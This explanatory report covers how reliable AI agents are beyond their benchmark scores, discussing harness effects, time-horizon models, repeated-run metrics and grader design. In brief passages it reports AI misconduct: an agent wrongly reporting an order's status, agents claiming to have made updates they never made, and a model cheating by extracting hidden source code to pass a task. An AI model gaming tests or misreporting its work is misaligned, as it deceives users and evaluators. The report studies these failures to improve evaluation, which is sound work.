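# How reliable AI agents are beyond their benchmark scores

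## What a benchmark score says about an agent, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools (a web browser, a command line, a company's order database) and reading what comes back. For example, it may open a dozen files, change three of them, run the tests and start over. Developers and buyers mostly compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The published result is usually a single headline score, the average share of tasks the agent completed.

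Headline scores are now very high. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 642 programming tasks from real software projects. The best, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4%, and the weakest solved 87.2%. A year earlier, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original task set, with tasks that may take a professional engineer hours to days, and no model tested reached 45%. Dan and colleagues have since repaired or removed many faulty tasks, which accounts for part of the rise. Agents can do this kind of work, but a score of 99.4% doesn't show whether the same agent would solve the same tasks again tomorrow or cope with a differently worded request, or how much damage it does when it fails.

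### One task, from request to database record

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes full transcripts of several runs of a customer-service agent. In one, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from a delivered order: a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat that works with Apple HomeKit for one that works with Google Home. A second language model plays Rossi, following written instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

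The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. Here the harness gives GPT-4o the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, and stops the run after 30 actions.

The agent first has to identify the customer. Rossi declines to share an email address but offers a name and zip code, so the agent calls a tool that uses them to look up the customer number. It then fetches the order and the list of keyboards. The keyboard Rossi wants is out of stock, so Rossi settles for one without a backlight at $269.16. The agent describes the exchange, asks Rossi to confirm it, and calls the exchange tool once Rossi agrees. The tool changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested" and records that $3.17 is due back to the customer.

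Then Rossi brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one, gets Rossi's approval again and calls the exchange tool a second time. The call returns an error because the shop only exchanges orders whose status is "delivered", and this order no longer has that status. The policy allows one exchange call per order and requires the agent to collect every item first. The agent passes the case to human staff and wrongly notes that the order's status is still "delivered".

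The transcript is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and result. The grader is whatever determines whether the run succeeded. In τ-bench, the grader is a short program that compares the final database with the one correct end state, which here contains a single exchange covering both items. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's messages contained certain facts, such as a refund amount. If either check fails, the run scores 0. Rossi's run scores 0 even though one of the two exchanges went through.

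Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an agent's work from the final state of its environment. The distinction matters for all such tests because an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no reservation. Graders can examine the transcript, the final state or both. A program is a cheap and repeatable grader, but it tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Another language model can grade open-ended work, but its grades need checking against human judgment. Human experts can also grade, but they are slow and expensive.

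### Four benchmarks

Four benchmarks come up often in research on agents. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks like Rossi's and 50 airline tasks, all with the same kind of database check.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and the text of a reported issue, and must change the code to resolve the issue. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the changed code must pass both the hidden tests that failed before the original developers' fix and the hidden tests that already passed before it. OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*).

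SWE-bench Pro keeps the same format but has longer tasks. Deng and colleagues drew 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files. The agent also receives a list of requirements and the names of any functions that the tests expect. Human reviewers checked the tests. Dan and colleagues repaired the public set of 731 tasks, and their version has 642.

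GAIA is a set of 466 questions, in three levels of difficulty, that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One question, reproduced in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance to the Moon at record pace. Each question has one short correct answer, and the grader described in *GAIA* (2023) checks for a near-exact match.

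### How the score comes about, and whose score it is

Each attempt at a task yields a 1 or a 0. If an agent attempts task *t* a total of *n* times and succeeds *c* times, its success rate on that task is *c/n*, and the headline score is the average of these rates over all *T* tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

With one attempt per task, the score is the share of tasks passed. Claude Opus 5 passed 638 of 642 tasks, or 99.4%, and Dan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 98.4% to 99.8%. The runner-up, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 99.1%, with an interval of 98.0% to 99.6%. The two intervals largely overlap, so the ranking means little.

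A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. Anthropic's guide defines evaluating an agent as evaluating both at once. Dan and colleagues report results for each combination of model, harness and the setting for how long the model reasons. How much the harness matters has changed over time. In 2024, OpenAI pointed to a very large gap between harnesses for GPT-4, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) contain later cases. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, and Dan and colleagues tested newer models, each in three harnesses.

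| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite (an easier subset) | 2.7% | 28.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.1 | GAIA | 49.7% | 50.3% | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Inkling | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 84.1% | 91.6% | Dan and colleagues |
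| Kimi K3 | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 96.0% | 97.7% | Dan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | Liu and Han |

The choice of harness seems to affect the strongest recent models least. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also finds that the gain from a complex harness over a simple one generally shrinks as models improve. Liu and Han point out that almost all of the older comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once, so nobody could tell a harness effect from the ordinary variation between two runs.

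Liu and Han therefore reran their seven models with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did rerunning the same setup. Switching the model changed 26%. Particular pairings did show real harness effects. The OpenCode harness lowered the score of the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set, probably because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended that way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than a rival harness on the hard tasks.

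For a frontier model in late 2026, a different harness probably shifts the score by a few points, but for a weaker model it can still determine how it ranks. Even one evaluator's scores may not be comparable over time. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in its own harness, which it upgraded significantly in February 2026.

### Validity and reliability

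Validity and reliability are separate questions about any headline score. Validity is whether the score measures the intended ability, and reliability is whether that ability holds from run to run and under new conditions.

Under Dan and colleagues' strict criterion, a task is valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. One SWE-bench Pro task failed correct work (a false fail) because its instruction led agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app", while the hidden test required "Sample". The opposite error, a false pass, is possible in τ-bench. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation and still score 1 because the final database is correct.

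Whether a benchmark is sound and whether an agent performs consistently on it are separate questions. A single run of even a flawless benchmark doesn't show whether the agent would get the same result again. Repeated runs don't fix a faulty test either. An agent that fails the faulty "Sample.app" task ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent, but we learn nothing about its skill from those failures.

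Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents. It needs a clear notion of failure, but an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. It also needs a known range of demands and operating conditions, and an agent on the open web can encounter almost anything. They therefore examined what safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking check in practice, and found four concerns that recur under different names.

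The first is consistency, which means the system should behave the same way whenever the same situation comes up. A reactor's protection system has to respond identically every time conditions warrant a shutdown, so a good average is not enough.

Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions are less than ideal. Carmakers test how vehicles respond to failed sensors and bad weather, and the US aviation regulator requires sensor tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. The aim is for performance to decline gradually under stress instead of collapsing. For an agent, difficult conditions include a tool that times out, a database that returns its fields in a new order, or a customer who writes "end my plan" where the test said "cancel my subscription".

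Predictability means that people can tell when the system is likely to fail. Nuclear risk analysts model thousands of ways a reactor can go wrong and assign a probability to each, and many safety systems switch to a restricted "safe mode" when uncertainty passes a threshold. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues check whether an agent reports less confidence on the tasks it gets wrong.

The last concern is how severe failures are. Aviation certification aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but tolerates far more frequent minor faults. Rabanser and colleagues call this "safety", in the narrow sense that harm stays within bounds when something goes wrong.

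### Two agents that both score 90%

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy is about how often an agent fails, while reliability is about the nature of its failures. Suppose agents A and B each handle 100 kinds of customer request. Both could score 90% and still fail in very different ways.

Two agents can both score about 90% on a benchmark of 100 kinds of task but fail in different ways. Agent A completes the same 90 kinds every time and always fails the other ten, so its operator can identify those ten and send them to a person. Agent B can do all 100 but fails any given one about one time in ten, so its operator can't avoid the failures by setting aside particular kinds of task.

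If customers phrase their requests differently, A might stay at 90% while B drops to 70%. The published score would still be the same for both, because it comes from the original wording. The agents might also differ in how they report their confidence. Suppose A reports 95% on the requests it completes and 20% on those it fails, while B reports 90% every time. B's figure is exactly right on average, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. When A fails, it may leave a request unanswered, while B may occasionally send a refund to the wrong customer.

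An agent can be better than another on one property and worse on a different one. For example, an agent that always fails the same ten requests might fail them by deleting records. More of a property is also not always better. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but poor at its job.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction disappears for an agent that never fails, since it is consistent by definition and can safely claim full confidence, but they argue that agents on realistic tasks are far from that point. The scores of late 2026 weaken this argument, at least for programming, because an agent that succeeds in 99.4% of attempts has little room to be inconsistent on those tasks. But those scores cover only the test conditions, so they don't show how robust the agent is under other conditions or how severe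 its failures are. At that success rate, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day also gets about 60 of them wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that unattended, high-stakes work needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the nature of the failures stops mattering. That threshold is their judgment, not a measurement, and a shop that uses an agent to exchange keyboards could reasonably accept a lower rate.

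## How errors add up over long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a short one. An agent that rarely fails a ten-minute job may therefore fail most jobs that take a day, and a benchmark of short tasks won't reveal this. In simple calculations, small error rates can add up quickly, but researchers disagree about how closely those calculations match the performance of real agents.

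### The compounding-error model

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps and that the agent gets each step right with probability $p$. If the steps are independent and a single wrong step ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Setting $p^n$ equal to a target success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

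$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the achievable task about ten times longer. A rise from 99% to 99.9%, which would look negligible on a benchmark of single steps, extends the task an agent has even odds of completing from 69 steps to 693. The achievable task is much shorter when the user needs high reliability. At 99% reliability, the agent in the top row can be trusted with only one step.

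### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks have no set number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their length by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version.

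METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the intended task. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time $t$:

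$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

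A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and the odds can vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

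### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The proposal is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. This is the compounding-error model with very small steps, and it makes success decay like a radioactive isotope:

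$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with even odds of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate $s$ follows directly:

$$\frac{T_s}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (0.223/0.693). The 99% horizon is about 0.0145 times the 50% horizon (0.01005/0.693), or roughly one seventieth. At the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in early 2025, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a four-month doubling time, which fits recent years better, the wait is about two years.

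METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on GPT-5, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Predicted 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 51 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |

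Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas the constant-rate model predicts a factor of about three.

Part of the gap may come from errors in the human times. In a March note, METR (2026) estimates that correcting these errors could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though both estimates are very uncertain. For GPT-5, those corrections would give horizons of roughly 96 and 30 minutes. The ratio would then be 0.31, almost exactly what Ord predicted, so the measured gap can't establish whether the prediction holds.

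The comparison is no easier with newer models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the error rate were constant, the model's 80% horizon would be about four hours, or anywhere from 1.7 to 21 hours across that interval. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its 228-task suite contains so few very long tasks.

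METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. Any 99% figure is therefore extrapolated from a curve and depends heavily on which curve is chosen.

### Replies to Ord

Jacob Hilton's reply, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, models success without dividing tasks into steps. A Bradley–Terry score is a rating like those used in chess, where each player's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two scores. Hilton treats the agent and the task as the two players and uses the task's length as its score. In the simplest case, the agent succeeds with probability $h/(h+t)$, where $t$ is the task's length and $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon. This is METR's curve with $\beta = 1$. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, very close to the measured figure for Claude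 3.7 Sonnet. In this model, agents fail more often on longer tasks because those tasks are harder, and nothing has to accumulate while the agent works.

Hamilton (2026) kept Ord's idea of failure over time but let the rate change, using a standard curve from survival analysis called the Weibull distribution:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the failure rate is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and that this effect is much stronger in people.

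Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), concluding that the constant rate was probably wrong, mainly because every model's estimated $\kappa$ was significantly below 1. A declining rate makes the outlook better for very long tasks and worse for short ones that need to be done reliably. The table compares the three curves, using $\kappa = 0.6$ for Hamilton's.

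| Curve | 80% horizon, relative to the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, relative to the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.32 | 1/69 | 0.1% |
| Difficulty rating | 0.25 | 1/99 | 9% |
| Falling rate | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 6% |

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives it a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the falling rate gives 37 seconds. METR's data don't settle whether the Weibull curve or METR's own curve is better, since Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven models. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

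The time scale that all these curves share is also a problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data, rather than assumed, how human time translates into difficulty for 26 AI models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. That flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a fixed chance of failure per human minute.

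### Easy and hard tasks in one average

A falling curve for a whole benchmark doesn't show that the failure rate falls inside any single task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the average success rate behaves differently:

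| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant rate fitted at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |

The average success rate is lower than a constant error rate predicts on short tasks and higher on long ones, as in Hamilton's fits. This is because almost all the successes at eight hours come from easy tasks, not because the agent errs less often as it goes. The human results have the same weakness because they combine people of different ability.

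Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, METR's curve can be reproduced exactly by a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or by a mixture of tasks in which the failure rate rises from beginning to end. METR can't tell which of these is happening from the curve alone, however precisely it is measured.

Running the same tasks twice shows how much of the variation in success comes from the tasks themselves. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs succeed on 50% of tasks. If it instead has an independent 50% chance of success on every run, both succeed on only about 25% of tasks. Zhao used the share of tasks on which both runs succeed to estimate the failure rate within tasks.

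None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate. For all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. In the enlarged suite, they pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites independently reached a similar conclusion. The case for a falling rate now looks weak, but I would not confidently claim that the rate rises.

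### What happens inside a long task

All of these readings assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with arithmetic chains. The model gets a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it must multiply the current number by the next entry in one list, then add the next entry in the other. Every step has a known correct answer, and a 24-step task is exactly the first half of a 48-step task.

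In Zhao's pilot, lengthening a task made two open models less likely to get its early steps right. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell further, by 31.5 percentage points, when Zhao extended the task from 48 steps to 96.

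The compounding-error model would have greatly overestimated success here. Qwen3-8B succeeded 87% of the time over 24 steps, so the model predicts 76% success over 48 steps (0.87 squared), but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of runs got all 48 steps right. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting up a long job may therefore help if someone or something can check the intermediate result. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be different for leading agents.

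Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also isolated execution by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge that a synthetic task required, so that it only had to carry out the steps. They found that a model's earlier errors, which stay in the text it reads before each new step, make later errors more likely.

This finding matters when a task can still be rescued after an error. Under the strict compounding-error model it would make no difference, because the first error ruins the task. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired error, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. If each error also makes the next one more likely, or makes repair harder, the agent loses some of that gain.

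Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at repairing their errors. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by a later model. They found that the older model tended to repeat failed actions, while the later one adapted to its mistakes much better. But some errors can't be undone. The customer-service agent that exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard too early could not add the thermostat afterwards, even if it noticed the mistake.

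### The puzzle study of 2025

A public argument about whether AI models can reason also centred on long sequences of steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with versions that answer directly. The direct versions did better on simple puzzles and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Both failed on the hardest puzzles, however much computation they used, and the researchers described this as a collapse of reasoning.

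The compounding-error model offers a less dramatic explanation for an apparent collapse on larger puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. An AI model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the seven-disk puzzle (127 moves) 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle (4,095 moves) 2% of the time, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a compounding-error model of this kind to compare puzzles, and also accounts for how many moves are available at each step. The number of moves grows differently with size in each puzzle. The checker-jumping puzzle needs only 120 moves with ten checkers of each colour.

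Critics also found faults in the test. The models had to write out every move, and a fifteen-disk solution has 32,767 of them, which can exceed what a model can output. A model could therefore fail the test even if it knew the method. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. It also noted that models used far fewer tokens once a puzzle exceeded their limits, and suggested that they had implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish.

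Tools remove much of the original difficulty. An agent that can run code can generate every Tower of Hanoi move with a short program, which is the same length for three disks or fifteen. The study is still a fair record of how the models of early 2025 handled long written solutions without tools, but it provides little evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

### Longer tasks in 2026

Agents now complete much longer tasks than those models could. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Progress is less even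 on open-ended work. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

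Cheating also makes an agent's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating.

Records of real work give much shorter horizons. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's internal data with an extrapolation of METR's chart. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times OpenAI's estimate, so OpenAI's estimate must have been about 12 minutes.

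The two sets of tasks are very different, which probably explains much of that gap. METR's earlier suite consisted of self-contained tasks with automatic grading, while work inside a company depends on context that the agent may not have. But OpenAI's figures also fit poorly with a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete about 95% of 12-minute tasks, whereas Naam's comparison implies about 80%. The figures may cover different months and models, so the calculation is rough. Still, it suggests that an agent can sometimes finish long tasks without being dependable on short ones.

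## Running the same task many times

The most direct way to test an agent's reliability is to give it the same task several times. Researchers usually summarise the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. pass@k suits tasks where someone can check every attempt and keep a good one, such as writing code that has a trustworthy set of tests. pass^k is more relevant to customer service, where each attempt affects a real customer and can't be discarded for a better one.

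### pass@k and pass^k

The two agents described earlier both score 90%. Agent A succeeds on the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 90%. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on each task, so its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. B scores higher on pass@8 because it almost never fails a task eight times in a row, while A stays at 90%.

If an agent succeeds in $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

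$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$, and $\binom{c}{k}$ is the number of those picks that contain only successes. Suppose seven of ten runs succeed. Of the 120 ways to pick three runs, 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^3 is 29% and pass@3 is 99%. Cubing the success rate would instead give 34% for pass^3. That method overestimates on average, because a lucky extra success raises the cube by more than an unlucky failure lowers it. A benchmark's pass^k or pass@k is the average over its tasks.

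Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k runs, with τ-bench in 2024. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. With that average, its pass^8 would have been only 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks reliably and many more only sometimes. The researchers also found faulty tasks by running GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and checking the ones it rarely or never solved.

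### Repeated runs of 2026 models

Much stronger agents still show this gap on hard tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 45 auditing tasks and ran each task eight times. The agent gets the records of an invented company and fills in a spreadsheet documenting the audit checks. It passes only if it meets every criterion that applies, out of about ten. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) covers 555 tasks in customer-management software, and *Unsatz* (2026) includes repeated runs on 20 problems in scientific discovery.

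| Model | Tasks | Runs per task | Average success | Tasks passed every time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 | 8 | 69% | 44% | Huang and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 8 | 66% | 31% | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | 8 | 44% | 13% | Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 3 | 62% | 40% | *Unsatz* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 3 | 48% | 35% | *Unsatz* |
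| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 555 | 3 | 86% | 78% | *CRM-Agent-Bench* |

Passing all eight runs is harder than passing all three, so only rows with the same number of runs are comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to Agent A than to Agent B. If it had the same chance of passing every audit task, it would have passed only about 5% of them in all eight runs.

Which agent is better may depend on how many attempts the user can make. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks written by engineers who knew the codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned full credit all five times on 15 tasks, against nine for Opus. Someone who can review several attempts might prefer Opus, while someone who needs the same job done right every time might prefer Astra, although a difference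 of six tasks is weak evidence. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) of 96.5% and a pass^3 (success in all three) of 77.1%, even on a small set of 17 tasks that it mostly solves.

An agent's average score can also stay the same while many of its results on individual tasks change. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of the 555 tasks in each of two rounds of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five repeats of 50 tasks, in which only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. The instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks, and most scores barely changed. Tasks with a recorded success tended to do worse on the repeats, while those with a recorded failure tended to do better, so the changes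 almost cancelled out in the average.

All of these benchmarks are hard for the models tested on them. An agent that succeeds in 99.4% of attempts, as Claude Opus 5 did on SWE-bench Pro V2, must have a pass^8 of at least about 95%, because if each attempt has a 0.6% chance of failing, the chance that any of eight attempts fails is at most 4.8%.

### ThinkingBox

In Microsoft's ThinkingBox study, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. As in τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer or employee, and the grader checks the database.

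Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a traveller wants a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the preference to the booking, and close the support ticket with the right resolution. An agent can tell the traveller it has added the request while the field in the booking is still empty.

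To catch such cases, the grader computes a hash (a short code that changes if any of the data changes) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the correct one. The run fails if the database has a wrong value, a missing update or an extra record. The agent may call its tools in any order, as long as the final records are correct. For 30 of the 507 tasks, a language model also checks the final message. In this task, it checks whether the agent warned the traveller that the quiet room depends on availability.

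Li and colleagues then asked how many failures a weaker grader would have missed. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 had failed. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent had called a tool that changes records and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. At least 56% of all runs that met these three conditions had left the database in the wrong state, even if every successful run met them too. The share should be lower for the strongest agents, because these 12 models succeeded only 34% of the time on average.

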